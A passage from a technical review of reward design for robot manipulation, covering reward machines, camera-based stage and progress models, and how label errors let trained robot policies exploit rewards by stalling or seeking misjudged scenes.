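If a stage is part of the goal, it belongs in the success test as well as the reward. Otherwise a policy that skips it will still count as successful. Xu and colleagues include the stage in both for a task in which a humanoid pushes a box with its hands and then kicks it to a mark. Their success test requires the box to travel at least 1 metre after the last hand contact. A robot that pushes the box all the way to the mark fails, because the user asked for a push followed by a kick.

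Safety needs a separate check, because the final state may look the same after a gentle push and a violent one. A limit on force addresses damage directly, whereas requiring a grasp would forbid the gentle push and still allow the gripper to crush the object.

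## Writing the stages as a reward machine

A reward program that stores flags, makes one stage depend on another and sometimes moves back a stage is hard to check by reading its code. A reward machine puts the same logic into a table that lists each move between stages and its reward. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced these machines so that a learning algorithm could use the structure of a reward as well as its value.

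A reward machine has five parts:

- a finite set of machine states, including a start state;
- a set of propositions, which are yes-or-no statements such as "the gripper holds the can";
- a labelling function L, which reports the propositions that are true after each step;
- a transition function δᵤ, which gives the next machine state;
- a reward function δᵣ.

The stage indicators from earlier sections can serve as propositions, and the labelling function is then the code that computes them. When action a takes the simulator from state s to state s′, the program computes

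σ = L(s, a, s′), u′ = δᵤ(u, σ), r = δᵣ(u, σ)

where u is the current machine state, σ is the set of true propositions, u′ is the next machine state and r is the reward. In this simple form the reward is a number. *Reward Machines* also lets each machine state have its own reward function of s, a and s′, so that a within-stage term such as the distance to the can applies in one machine state only.

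Both u′ and r depend only on u, s, a and s′. The reward is therefore Markovian if the learner treats the pair (s, u) as the state, even when the reward depends on history that s doesn't record. For the first-grasp bonus, the machine state u records whether the arm has held the can before. Ordinary reinforcement learning then works with u as an extra input to the policy and the value function.

A reward machine has finite memory. It can implement hysteresis with two states and a minimum duration of ten steps with about ten states, but it cannot count grasps without limit or store the exact maximum height reached so far.

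### Pick-and-place as a table

The machine below gives the arm 1 point for each new stage. "Done" ends the episode.

| Machine state | Proposition | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Gripper at the can | At can | 1 |
| Start | Otherwise | Start | 0 |
| At can | Can held | Holding | 1 |
| At can | Otherwise | At can | 0 |
| Holding | Can off the table | Lifted | 1 |
| Holding | Otherwise | Holding | 0 |
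| Lifted | Can in the bin | Done | 1 |
| Lifted | Otherwise | Lifted | 0 |

No row leads back to an earlier stage, so the machine acts as a latch. If the arm drops the can after lifting it, the machine stays in Lifted. The order is also strict. No row leads from Start to Done, so an arm that knocks the can straight into the bin gets no reward for it.

Small changes to the rows reproduce the other designs. The last column gives the total reward for the earlier eight-step episode, in which the arm lifts the can, drops it, picks it up again and puts it in the bin.

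| Change to the table | Design it reproduces | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | Latched indicators, each bonus once | 4 |
| After a drop, return to the highest stage that is still true, for a reward of 0 | Recomputed indicators with entry bonuses | 7 |
| The same rows back, but each subtracts the bonuses for the lost stages | Entry bonuses charged back on exit | 4 |
| From every machine state, go to Done when the can is in the bin | Shortcuts allowed | 4 |

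The reward on a shortcut row affects which route is worth more. If the row from Start to Done gives 1 point, an arm that knocks the can in earns 1 and an arm that goes through every stage earns 4, so the machine allows the shortcut but still rewards the full route more. If the row gives 4 points, both routes earn 4 before discounting, and discounting makes the faster one worth more.

In the version with recomputed indicators, the next machine state is the highest stage that is true now, whatever the machine state was before. All the machine states therefore have the same rows, and if the reward is the stage number at each step, the designer can merge them into one. A max-over-stages reward like the one in robosuite's PickPlace also needs only one machine state, because it depends only on the current scene. *Reward Machines* states that one machine state is enough for any Markovian reward,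 which includes a plain entry bonus.

### Paying loops

Writing a reward as a machine doesn't remove reward cycles. In the second version above, an arm at the can earns 1 point for closing its fingers and 0 for opening them, and it can repeat this. But the table makes such loops easier to find, because the designer can add up the rewards along every path that returns to its starting machine state. If the total is positive, the arm may be able to collect it repeatedly. The shortest such path is a single row that leads back to its own machine state with a positive reward, which can encourage the arm to stall.

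*Reward Machines* deliberately includes a loop with a positive total reward. A simulated cheetah-like robot receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, and the machine has no end state. A loop of grasping and releasing would have the same form, so a positive total shows only that the designer should decide whether the loop is intended. The check can also flag loops that are physically impossible, and it can miss a badly written within-stage term that rewards shaking the object without any change of machine state.

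### When the task needs memory

For simple pick-and-place, the current state is usually enough to compute the reward. A can in the bin is a success however it got there, and a can on the floor needs to be picked up whether or not the arm has held it before.

The task "lift the cup, show it to the camera, put it back" ends with the same scene it started with. If the reward were for the cup standing in its place, the arm would receive the reward before moving. A reward for the cup being in front of the camera would not train the arm to put it back. The reward for putting the cup down has to depend on whether the arm has already shown it to the camera.

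Two machine states are enough, apart from the end:

| Machine state | Proposition | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | Gripper holds the cup in front of the camera | Shown | 0 |
| Not shown | Otherwise | Not shown | 0 |
| Shown | Cup back in its place and released | Done | 1 |
| Shown | Otherwise | Shown | 0 |

Lifting doesn't need its own machine state, because the simulator's state already indicates whether the gripper holds the cup. If the arm drops the cup on the way back, the machine stays in Shown, so the arm can pick the cup up and finish without showing it again.

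Here both the policy and the value function need the memory. Halfway between the table and the camera, the arm should go up if it hasn't shown the cup yet and down if it has. Suppose the camera is 20 small moves above the table and the policy receives only the cup's position. At any given height, its odds of going up or down must then be the same before and after showing the cup. The best it can do is use even odds, which takes an average of 400 moves to reach the camera and 400 to return, compared with 40 moves in total for a policy that receives the machine state. A policy that receives the cup's position and joint speeds could use the arm's direction of travel in place of the memory, but it would lose that information whenever the arm paused.

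### What the machine adds to training

The program has the whole table, so it can work out the reward any movement would have earned in each machine state. Suppose the arm lifts the cup and puts it back without showing it. The real machine state is Not shown, so the reward is 0. The program can store a second copy of the last step with the machine state set to Shown, where the same movement earns 1 and ends the task. The learner then starts learning how to finish before it has ever shown the cup.

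Toro Icarte and colleagues built this reuse into a version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state. Their version keeps a separate set of estimates for each machine state. The version in *Reward Machines* adds the extra copies to the replay buffer of any algorithm that can learn from experience its current policy didn't produce. Both versions still converge to the best policy when the estimates are stored in a table rather than a neural network.

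In the cheetah task, an ordinary algorithm was no better than random after 30 million steps, while the same algorithm with reuse completed an average of nine laps per 1,000-step episode. Reuse took more computing time, especially with many tasks. In a game about touching coloured balls, it raised training time from 3.1 to 3.4 hours for a single task and from 3.1 to 23.4 hours for ten tasks at once.

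Reuse helps most when the robot produces later events by accident while working on earlier ones. In a second cheetah task, the robot had to pass five markers in a row and earned a large reward only at the last. Reuse enabled the robot to learn in some runs, but not reliably. Pick-and-place is closer to this task, because an arm that has never held the can has almost no lifts to reuse.

Training a separate policy for each move between machine states worked best on the row of markers. On the lap task, it completed only about six laps because each policy ran at full speed to its own marker and then overshot. An arm trained this way could have a similar problem if the quickest grasp were a poor one for placing the object.

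The program can also use the table to compute potentials for shaping. Two papers base the potential on d, the number of moves from a machine state to the end. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use the number of machine states minus d, and Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024), in *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation*, use γ^d. *Reward Machines* instead computes v, the best return available from each machine state, and uses −v. The next table shows all three potentials for the pick-and-place machine that has rows leading back after a drop, with γ = 0.99 and a task reward of 1 for the bin only.

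| Potential | Keep holding | Holding to Lifted | Drop from Lifted to Start | Lifted to Done, with the task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of machine states − d (Parac and colleagues) | −0.03 | 0.96 | −3.01 | 1.95 |
| γ^d (Baert and colleagues) | −0.01 | 0 | −0.04 | 1 |
| −v (*Reward Machines*) | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 2 |

None of the three potentials changes which policy is best, but they give very different feedback early in training. The first gives a clear reward for a lift and a penalty for a drop. The third gives slightly more for a drop than for a lift, and the arm loses that gain only later. In *Reward Machines*, shaping sped up two of the three learning methods in grid worlds but didn't help in continuous domains, and the sign may be part of the reason. Parac and colleagues found that their potential sped up learning on a simple grid-world task, but final performance was similar.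 For a robot arm, the first potential looks like the safest choice.

All three are flat inside a stage, so the designer still needs a within-stage term.

### Evidence from manipulation

*Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation* (Camacho and colleagues, 2021) found that a summary of the task's state can help even a robot that doesn't strictly need the memory. According to Baert and colleagues, the paper also showed that a reward machine can improve learning on fully Markovian tasks by turning a reward for success alone into more frequent feedback. The method could learn the reward machine from data, but people had to supply the propositions.

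Baert and colleagues removed that requirement. They recorded a scripted expert controlling a simulated arm to stack blocks or put them in set places. A standard image network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm grouped similar frames. Since the expert spends more time at subgoals than between them, each dense group became a machine state, with its most typical frame as the reference image. A proposition is true if the current image is close enough to a reference image, and the order of groups in the demonstrations determines the transitions.

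The method found the correct machine for all five tasks, using one to six demonstrations per task. The team then trained agents with these machines and with handwritten ones that used exact block positions, with ten runs per task. Learning curves were similar on most tasks. Agents with the handwritten machine reached a higher reward when stacking three blocks. Agents with the learned machine were more accurate on average when placing three blocks in any order, but only because two runs with the handwritten machine failed.

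Tasks whose steps can be done in any order need many demonstrations. With three blocks, the machine needs eight states, one for each set of blocks already in place, and showing every transition takes at least six demonstrations. Five blocks would need 32 states and at least 30 demonstrations. People also had to tune the image-distance threshold for each task. Each action was a complete pick-and-place movement, so the experiment provides little evidence about stages such as reaching or grasping.

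Language models now write similar machines. The staged programs in *SUN* and *InterEvolve* store an active stage and advance when a condition holds, so they are effectively reward machines. *SUN* also stores the best progress within a stage, which a finite set of machine states can't do exactly. The typical mistakes in *SUN*, such as a reversed axis, were in the propositions rather than in the order of the stages.

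*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (Li, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) learns a labelling function from recorded episodes in which the true propositions are marked. The system can then compute rewards for any reward machine that uses those propositions, so a new task needs a new table but no new reward code. In an image-based grid world and a simulated robot domain, agents learned behaviour that never appeared in the recordings, while methods that learned to interpret whole tasks failed. The system also learns to predict progress towards each proposition, which gives the agent guidance that potentials on machine states do not provide.

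### When the labels are wrong

Noise can enter through the rewards or the labels, and noisy rewards do less harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025, extended from a 2022 conference paper) lets each transition give a random reward from a fixed range. It proves that two machines with the same average rewards lead to the same best policy. Noisy rewards cause difficulty when a program has to infer the machine from experience, because older methods either find no machine that fits or add states to explain the noise. The paper's method avoids this if it is given the maximum size of the noise. It may still fail when one transition's range lies inside another's, such as 0.1 to 0.2 inside 0 to 1, and their averages differ.

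Wrong labels are the more serious problem and the main objection to reward machines. *Reward Machines* assumes that the labelling function is always right but acknowledges that this is often unrealistic. If the pick-and-place machine has no rows that lead back to earlier stages, one false "can held" moves it to Holding permanently, as with any latch. If it has rows that return it to the highest stage whose label is true, the next correct reading fixes the error.

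No such repair is possible in the cup task, because the later scene doesn't reveal whether the arm showed the cup. The machine needs memory for the same reason. If the test gives a false "shown" at 1% of steps, it will do so at least once in 33% of 40-step episodes. The arm can then put the cup back for the full reward without having shown it. The opposite error occurred in the experiments by Baert and colleagues, where the image comparison sometimes missed a correctly placed block. The agent could then stay stuck in one machine state until the episode ended.

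Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, compare three ways to estimate the machine state when labels are uncertain. The simplest treats each likely proposition as true, so one error carries over to all later machine states. The second keeps a probability for each machine state and updates it with every reading, as though each reading were new evidence. If a detector gives a 30% chance that a robot has dug up gold, digging at the same spot again raises the estimate to 51%, although nothing new has happened. In the cup task, if the arm held the cup at an awkward angle for ten readings of 30% each, the estimate would reach 97%.

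Agents exploited this error. In the mining task, they dug at the same spot repeatedly. In a cleaning task, they often stayed in the entrance hall while the estimated chance that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

The third method trains a network with memory to predict the machine state from the whole history of observations, so it can learn that repeated readings from one spot are not independent. It did almost as well as an agent with perfect labels in all four test environments, whereas an agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress. Training the network requires the true machine states, which came from 2,000 labelled episodes in each of the three larger environments, and the agent also trains on the true rewards. A simulator can provide both from privileged state, so the method should suit policies that train in simulation and then run on a real robot. But Li and colleagues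 tested the method in grid worlds and on a simulated robot car, and the events a robot arm must detect are harder.

Parac and colleagues learn the machine itself from noisy labels. Their method gives each recorded episode a weight and looks for a small machine that explains the episodes carrying most of the total weight, so it can ignore a few episodes with sensor errors. They tested it in grid worlds and the coloured-ball game, with noise on the sensor for the first event. It generally matched a handwritten machine at 90% sensor accuracy, and at 80% it fell behind only on a harder task. An older method that treats every label as correct did well on most tasks with perfect sensors but much worse with noisy ones.

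Long sequences remain difficult. At 80% accuracy, agents learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. If a sensor has to detect each event correctly at the first chance, the probability of detecting five in a row is 33%, compared with 51% for three. A four-stage pick-and-place task is as long as the sequences at which performance began to fall.

A learned reward machine can also leave out a stage that always has to happen. If an agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, the smallest reward machine that explains its successes contains only the office. Similarly, if an arm can't lift the can without grasping it, the smallest reward machine would omit the grasp. The designer would then have to add the grasp by hand, since that is often the stage where an agent early in training most needs a reward.

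## Estimating stages and progress from camera images

A designer who adds a missing grasp stage to a reward machine still needs a way to detect the grasp. Even DrS needs stage indicators from the simulator. A real robot has only camera images and joint readings, so a trained model has to estimate the stage from those.

The model's training images mostly show people or scripts doing the task well. A robot that learns by trial and error soon reaches scenes that no demonstration contains, and the model may score some of them far too highly. Reinforcement learning favours actions that earn reward, so it steers the robot towards these overrated scenes. A model that is accurate on demonstrations can therefore still produce a bad policy, so the trained policy's success rate matters more than the model's prediction error.

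### How a model learns that time is progress

The easiest way to label progress in a video is to give each frame the fraction of the video that has already passed. Frame 50 of 100 gets 0.5, and nobody has to mark any stages. But in a successful demonstration this label always rises, so a network can predict it from anything that changes steadily with time, such as the number of frames it has processed. The training data contain no examples in which a cup falls and the label drops. When the robot later drops a cup and keeps moving, the network's progress estimate may keep rising too.

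Progress labels based on elapsed time also vary for the same scene. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) studied T-shirt folding, where the time needed to flatten the shirt varies so much that a fully flattened shirt could get a label anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

ReWiND, an earlier reward model that several of these studies use for comparison, adds videos in which part of a demonstration runs backwards while the progress labels fall, so the network learns that progress can be lost. However, a reversed video shows a gripper carefully putting a cup back in its place, whereas in a real failure the cup might roll off the table. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out more generally that editing demonstrations can't produce failures the demonstrations never contained.

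Rewinding still helps, though the benefit may not show up in tests on held-out demonstrations. On those, SARM's squared error was slightly lower without rewound videos (0.008) than with them (0.009). But when the team used both versions to sort 36 real robot attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, the full model got 35 right and the version without rewinding got 30.

### Separating the stage from the progress within it

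REDS, which Kim, Heo and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares the camera image with a text description of each subtask and picks the closest match. Chen and colleagues describe its reward as a staircase with one step per subtask, plus a training term that favours rising rewards. They argue that the match becomes unreliable when descriptions are similar, as "fold the left sleeve" and "fold the right sleeve" might be. They also argue that the reward is nearly flat between steps, so the robot faces much the same problem as with the semi-sparse reward.

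SARM uses separate predictors for the stage and for the progress within it. To make the labels, people mark where each subtask starts and ends in the demonstrations, and the team averages the share of the time that each subtask takes. The label for a frame is

y = P + ατ

where P is the total average share of the earlier subtasks, α is the average share of the current one, and τ runs from 0 to 1 over the current subtask. Suppose flattening takes 60 of 80 seconds in one demonstration and 20 of 40 in another. Elapsed time would label the flat shirt 0.75 in the first and 0.5 in the second, while SARM labels it 0.625 in both.

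Within a subtask, the label still rises with elapsed time, even if a person spends 30 seconds fumbling with the cloth while flattening it. To counter this, the team left out demonstrations with serious mistakes and added rewound ones.

The model has two networks. The first reads a short sequence of images and joint positions and gives a probability for each stage. The second takes the most likely stage and estimates progress within it. Only the first frame carries a marker of its place in time, so the model can't simply count frames. It was trained on 500 demonstrations with coarse stage labels and 200 others with finer ones. A model trained on only the finer set sorted 20 of the 36 robot attempts correctly, while one trained on only the coarser set sorted 32 correctly, probably because the larger set contained a wider range of situations.

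ReWiND sorted 27 of the 36 correctly. The summary score printed for REDS is much lower, but REDS's counts by category also add up to 27, so it may have done just as well on this test.

In the policy experiment, the team used imitation to fine-tune a vision-language-action model on 200 hours of folding demonstrations of mixed quality. They used SARM to weight each short sequence of actions by how much it raised the progress score, giving full weight to sequences followed by a clear rise and none to those followed by a fall.

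| Training data | Folds a flat shirt | Folds a crumpled shirt |
|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weights | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

This is good evidence that a better progress model selects better demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that SARM works as a reward for trial and error, because a policy that copies recorded actions has no chance to find images that SARM misjudges. Chen and colleagues also report an improvement from reinforcement learning on a simulated pick-and-place task.

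### Stages that carry over to new tasks

SARM needs new stage labels and a new stage classifier for every task. Its successor, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), replaces task-specific stages with action primitives, short actions that recur in many tasks, such as pulling or pouring. The team collected 200 hours of real manipulation data from 100 tasks and found that 21 primitives accounted for more than 90% of the recorded time. They trained the classifier on a balanced selection of three hours per primitive, plus three hours of rare actions and resets. These formed a null class, which the classifier can choose when no primitive fits.

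A primitive is less informative than a stage number because it can recur within a task. An arm that clears ten plates from a table repeats the same pick-up primitive ten times. SARM2 therefore passes the predicted primitive to a second network, which also receives the task's name, the first image of the episode and the last few seconds of images. Different groups of primitives activate different parts of this network. Without the stage classifier, the second network's squared error on demonstrations from ten tasks rose from 0.020 to 0.034.

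SARM2 trains its second network to predict −(T − t)/T, the negative of the fraction of the episode that remains. This equals t/T − 1, so SARM2 returns to elapsed time as its label, and a low error on demonstrations partly measures how well the network estimates elapsed time. Rewound frames help counteract this reliance on time, as does a single round of correction in which people label about 100 of the first policy's attempts and the team retrains the model on them.

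That corrected model then stayed fixed while the robot collected and learned from its own attempts over three rounds. The comparison runs started from the same policy but were rewarded either for success alone or by Robometer, a general reward model trained partly on comparisons between whole attempts. Robometer was fine-tuned on the same data as SARM2.

| Policy | Shorts, starting flat | Shorts, starting crumpled | Cleaning a whiteboard |
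|---|---|---|---|
| Before the three rounds | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 10 of 20 |
| After, success-only reward | 7 of 12 | 2 of 12 | 11 of 20 |
| After, Robometer | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 13 of 20 |
| After, SARM2 | 12 of 12 | 8 of 12 | 18 of 20 |

These results are much closer to the intended use, because the policy's own behaviour affected what the model scored. But the learning method kept the policy near its starting point, which also limited how far it could move into scenes the model misjudges.

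*Grana* replaces a fixed list of stages with subtasks that the user describes in ordinary sentences, such as "insert the screw". A vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, picks the subtask that is still unfinished and estimates progress on it. If k of K subtasks are complete and progress on the current one is p, the overall score is (k + p)/K. For example, the score halfway through the seventh of nine subtasks is 6.5/9, or about 0.72.

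Grana's training also reduces the error from picking the wrong subtask. If the network picks a later subtask than the true one, its target for local progress is 0, and if it picks an earlier one, the target is 1. In the example, wrongly picking the eighth subtask should give 7/9 (0.78), and wrongly picking the sixth should give 6/9 (0.67). Both are within half a subtask of the right answer. Without this rule, the network might keep its local estimate of 0.5 when it picks the eighth subtask, and score the scene 0.83. Picking a subtask several steps away from the true one still causes a large error.

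The labels account for clumsy execution. People mark subtask boundaries and any intervals in which the robot works poorly or loses progress. Within an attempt, good execution raises the label 20 times as fast as poor execution. If the robot drops the screw, progress on the insertion falls to zero, but the six finished subtasks still count. Marking a video this way took 1.5 minutes per minute of footage, compared with 2.6 minutes for entering progress numbers directly.

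After training on 200 mostly short tasks, Grana identified the right subtask 69% of the time in a ten-step toy-car assembly it had not been trained on. With 15 labelled examples of the assembly, this rose to 95%. In a toy-aeroplane assembly, splitting the task into subtasks lowered the error by 17% compared with scoring the whole task directly, using the same base network and the same 15 examples.

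The Grana team tested reinforcement learning from recorded attempts on two tasks for which the model was given no reward labels. Policies trained on its scores succeeded in 65% of 20 trials at inserting a star-shaped piece and 67% of 12 trials at moving tubes to a rack, compared with at most 50% and 42% for any other reward source. On each of the two long assemblies, weighting demonstrations and robot attempts by Grana's scores gave 58% success, compared with 42% for equal weights, a difference of two trials out of 12. A second round, in which all the newly collected attempts were successful, gave larger gains, from 50% to 75% and from 42% to 67%. Even successful attempts contain actions that are not worth copying, and labeling the whole attempt a success doesn't identify them.

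When scoring a moment, Grana can use later frames, and the policy experiments scored attempts after they had ended. A robot that needs a reward at every step would have to do without those later frames or wait for them.

### Unfamiliar scenes and empty grippers

STDR, the method of Yang and colleagues, trains policies from scratch, which is a harder test. A vision-language model divides 30 expert videos per task into stages. A smaller network learns to predict these stages from a short run of images, so the vision-language model is not needed during reinforcement learning. Another network estimates progress within the stage, and the two outputs form the reward k/K + p/K described earlier.

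The progress network learns from elapsed time within each stage, and its training penalizes any drop in the score between consecutive frames of a demonstration. On their own, these two choices would strengthen the link between time and progress. Yang and colleagues add rewound videos to weaken that link. They also add two safeguards for scenes the demonstrations don't cover.

The first safeguard is a network that learns to reconstruct familiar images. If it reconstructs the current images badly, STDR resets the stage to the first one. A related check sets the progress to zero when the image is very unlike any expert image. As a result, STDR can't recognise a good solution that nobody demonstrated. If an arm tips an object up against a wall to get a better grip, its reward might drop from 0.6 to 0. This safeguard therefore enforces the demonstrated method fairly strictly, even though the reward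 has no explicit rule requiring it.

The second safeguard is a small network that keeps the stage from advancing past grasping until it detects a stable grasp. Removing this network caused the "stage leakage" described earlier.

With STDR's rewards, agents trained from scratch reached 96% success at pulling a cube, 94% at pushing one and 63% at PickCube. ManiSkill's hand-written rewards gave 96%, 93% and 96%. Rewards computed from images thus worked about as well as rewards computed from exact simulator state for pulling and pushing, but much worse for PickCube, which requires a grasp. Two older rewards that measure how closely the image resembles a goal image gave 5% or less on all three tasks. On Meta-World's window and button tasks, removing STDR's stage predictor and using one progress estimate for the whole task lowered final success rates.

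Yang and colleagues used the reward to score real videos, but did not train a policy on a real robot. The reward rose during successes and stayed low during failures such as a dropped object. These results are encouraging, but the robot in the videos was not being trained to maximize the reward.

### Finished-looking scenes with a step missing

A closed drawer looks the same from outside whether or not the robot has put anything in it. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain why a model sometimes needs to know what happened earlier. If the task is to open the drawer, put an object in and close it, a robot can skip the middle step and the final image will still look right.

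Successful demonstrations don't contain this mistake, so RoboLongR creates it artificially. It cuts a demonstration into segments and swaps two of them, so the video might show opening, closing and then placing. It sets the label to zero from the first misplaced frame onwards. A recurrent network, which carries information from one group of frames to the next, lets the model use events that are no longer visible.

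The program also corrects the model while the policy trains. If an attempt fails even though its score rose above 0.65 at some point, the program records it. After three such failures in a row on the same task, the model takes one training step that lowers its scores for all three attempts. This requires only knowing whether each attempt succeeded. But it lowers the scores for the whole attempt, so a robot that opened the drawer correctly and then failed to put the object in also loses credit for opening the drawer.

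RoboLongR learned its reward from 88 simulated tasks and 4,000 real robot videos. The team then trained policies on 18 other long tasks, starting from 20 demonstrations each. Imitation alone succeeded 7.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning succeeded 6.8% of the time with a success-only reward, 22.6% with ReWiND's reward, and 31.8% with RoboLongR's. RoboLongR's advantage over ReWiND was 14 percentage points on tasks in which earlier steps make later ones physically possible, but only 4 points on tasks with a flexible order, where the artificial swaps can penalize a valid sequence.

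Removing the swapped segments lowered average success to 24.3%, more than removing the corrections (28.4%) or the recurrent memory (28.9%) did. On a real robot, policies trained with RoboLongR succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and those trained with ReWiND in 10 of 40. On the drawer task, the counts were 7 of 10 and 2 of 10.

Under this reward, a robot can earn more by stalling than by finishing the task, a weakness that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The robot receives the progress score as its reward at every step, and success ends the episode without a bonus. A robot that holds a score of 0.65 for another 400 steps collects about 64 in discounted reward (γ = 0.99), while one that finishes immediately gets at most 1. The correction rule doesn't prevent this, because it activates only when the score exceeds 0.65. Policies still improved, perhaps because they started from demonstrations and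 trained for only 200,000 steps per simulated task, which is as few as 400 full-length episodes. They might learn to stall with more training.

### Labels that fall when the robot loses ground

Real failures can supply what rewound and shuffled videos lack, but someone has to decide how much progress remains after a failure. *Predictive Long-Horizon Progress Modeling with Action-Aware Quantification* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) gives rules for this. Each type of action has a fixed weight, based on how long it usually takes. An action that advances the task earns its full weight, and a failed attempt temporarily earns half. An action that destroys an earlier result cancels the credit for that result.

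Suppose grasping a block has a weight of 2 and placing it a weight of 3, so the subtask is worth 5. One clumsy attempt would then give the following labels.

| Event | Change in credit | Progress afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Fingers close on the block but slip off | +1, then −1 | 0.2, then 0 |
| Grasps the block | +2 | 0.4 |
| Places it | +3 | 1 |
| Knocks it off the stack | −5 | 0 |
| Grasps and places it again | +5 | 1 |

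A person or a vision-language model only has to identify the actions and their effects, and a program then computes the numbers. The resulting data set has more than 800 hours of robot and human video. Under these rules, a robot can also lose credit for one subtask while it works on another, for instance by bumping into a finished stack. Grana's labels don't allow for that, since they are based on the assumption that finished subtasks stay finished.

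The model trained on these labels, NimCritic, also learns to predict future video frames. Its output doesn't fully follow the labelling rules. It scores each subtask as a separate clip, and the formula that combines the clips keeps each earlier clip's final score. If the robot knocks over a finished stack during the next subtask, nothing in the formula directly lowers the combined score. The formula also weights each clip by its length, so computing the overall score requires the complete video.

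In a large set of recorded attempts by different policies, NimCritic found 97% of the successes that people had selected. That figure doesn't include failures that the model wrongly accepted, which are the more dangerous mistake in a reward. The experiments test prediction and retrieval but not policy training, so NimCritic's value as a reward is still unknown.

*Event2Reward* avoids numerical labels for failures. If a cup slips out of the gripper, it is hard to say whether 20% or 40% of the task remains done, but the scene clearly shows less progress than the moment before the slip. People and a vision-language model therefore mark stalls, losses and recoveries, and the training only compares scores within the same attempt. For a loss followed by a recovery, the penalty on a score p during the loss is

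max(0, p − min(a, r) + m)²

where a is the score before the loss, r is the score after the recovery and m is a small margin. If a is 0.6, r is 0.7 and m is 0.1, the model incurs a penalty whenever it scores the fallen cup above 0.5.

Such comparisons show whether progress rose or fell, but not by how much. When Nie and colleagues continued training with comparisons alone, the scores agreed with more of the comparisons than with any other method, but nearly all the scores were close to zero and varied by only about 0.002 within an attempt, which is too little to guide a robot. The full method therefore keeps elapsed time as the label for successful attempts without setbacks, where it is a reasonable measure of progress, and uses comparisons for the rest.

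Adding comparisons to the time labels raised the policies' success rate, averaged over training on four simulated tasks, from 20% to 37%. Adding judgments about which whole attempt was better, instead of the comparisons, gave 19%. The comparisons improved the policies even though the reward model still missed many setbacks. In a separate test on attempts that ended with an unrecovered loss, it ranked the scenes correctly only 54% of the time, up from 42% with time labels alone.

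The main experiment covered 40 tasks in the simulation benchmark LIBERO. The reward models stayed frozen while each policy learned small corrections to an existing vision-language-action model. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Reward | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 37 | 47 | 66 | 27 |
| Robo-Dopamine | 37 | 58 | 64 | 32 |
| Robometer | 34 | 61 | 56 | 41 |
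| Event2Reward | 47 | 72 | 76 | 55 |

In the Goal tasks, policies did worse with Robometer than with no progress model, so a learned reward can hurt performance. On real robots, 30 minutes of training with Event2Reward led to 60% success on three insertion tasks and 90% on three easier ones, compared with 38% and 82% for Robometer. For each task, a person needed about a minute to mark the events in five flawed attempts.

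### Fine-tuning with the correct stages

*STARE-VLA* gives some idea of how much a policy would gain from correct stage estimates, because it fine-tunes vision-language-action models using stages from the simulator. Rules on positions and contacts mark the boundaries between reaching, grasping, transporting and placing, and the robot earns a potential-based reward for progress within each stage.

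On four ManiSkill tasks, this raised average success to 93.4%, from 70.5% for an existing method with a sparse reward. Nearly all the gain came from two tasks that require precision, stacking a cube (64% to 93%) and standing a peg upright (32% to 90%). On four easier tasks in another simulator, the average rose only from 92.5% to 94.6%. With a second, stronger starting model, the ManiSkill average rose from 80% to 87%.

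*STARE-VLA* also uses stages to learn from recorded attempts. Ordinary preference training compares a whole success with a whole failure, so it penalizes a good grasp in a failed attempt. The staged version compares two attempts at the same stage, and only if both completed the stage before it. On the same ManiSkill tasks, this gave 21% success, compared with 18% from comparing whole attempts. Practice in the simulator raised success far more than switching to staged comparisons did.

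### How each kind of error affects the policy

When the model misses a stage, the robot loses reward for correct behavior. In STDR's four-stage reward, a perfect grasp earns 0.5 and an arm halfway through carrying earns 0.625. If the model mistakes the carrying arm for an unfamiliar scene in more than 20% of frames and gives it 0, the arm earns more on average by holding still after the grasp. The effect also depends on which stage is missed. *STARE-VLA* switched off its staged reward for one stage at a time. Success dropped moderately without the reward for reaching or grasping, but by more than 20 percentage points without the reward for the final placing or uprighting.

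When a model wrongly detects a completed stage, the robot gets reward for something it hasn't done and can learn to seek out the error. If STDR's model scored an empty gripper over the bin as a completed carry, the arm would receive 0.75 there, compared with 0.25 for a perfect reach. Even if this happened in only 40% of frames at that spot, the arm would still average at least 0.3, more than it would get for the reach.

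A single accuracy figure is therefore a poor guide. The damage from missed stages depends on how often the model errs along the normal route, which a test on demonstrations can measure, but false stages do damage according to the model's worst error among all the scenes the robot can reach. A classifier that is right on 99% of demonstration frames may still get one gripper position wrong every time, and the robot may well find that position during reinforcement learning.

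More training images may not fix false stages caused by confusing two similar-looking stages. A closed drawer looks the same whether or not the object is inside, so the model needs a memory of the object going in. If the confusion comes from the stage descriptions, as it can in REDS, clearer wording or a separate stage classifier may be enough. In either case, the robot tends to skip a whole step and do the rest well, which is harder to notice than stopping.

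How much harm all these errors do can depend on how the reward uses the estimate. STDR and RoboLongR give the robot the score at every step, so a robot that spends 100 steps in a scene wrongly scored at 0.75 collects 75 points. Event2Reward uses the score as a potential, so the robot gains nothing extra by staying in the scene, and the errors can slow learning but not change which policy is best. Using a potential therefore seems safer for a camera-based model, if the robot has a reliable success test.

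### Longer training against a fixed model

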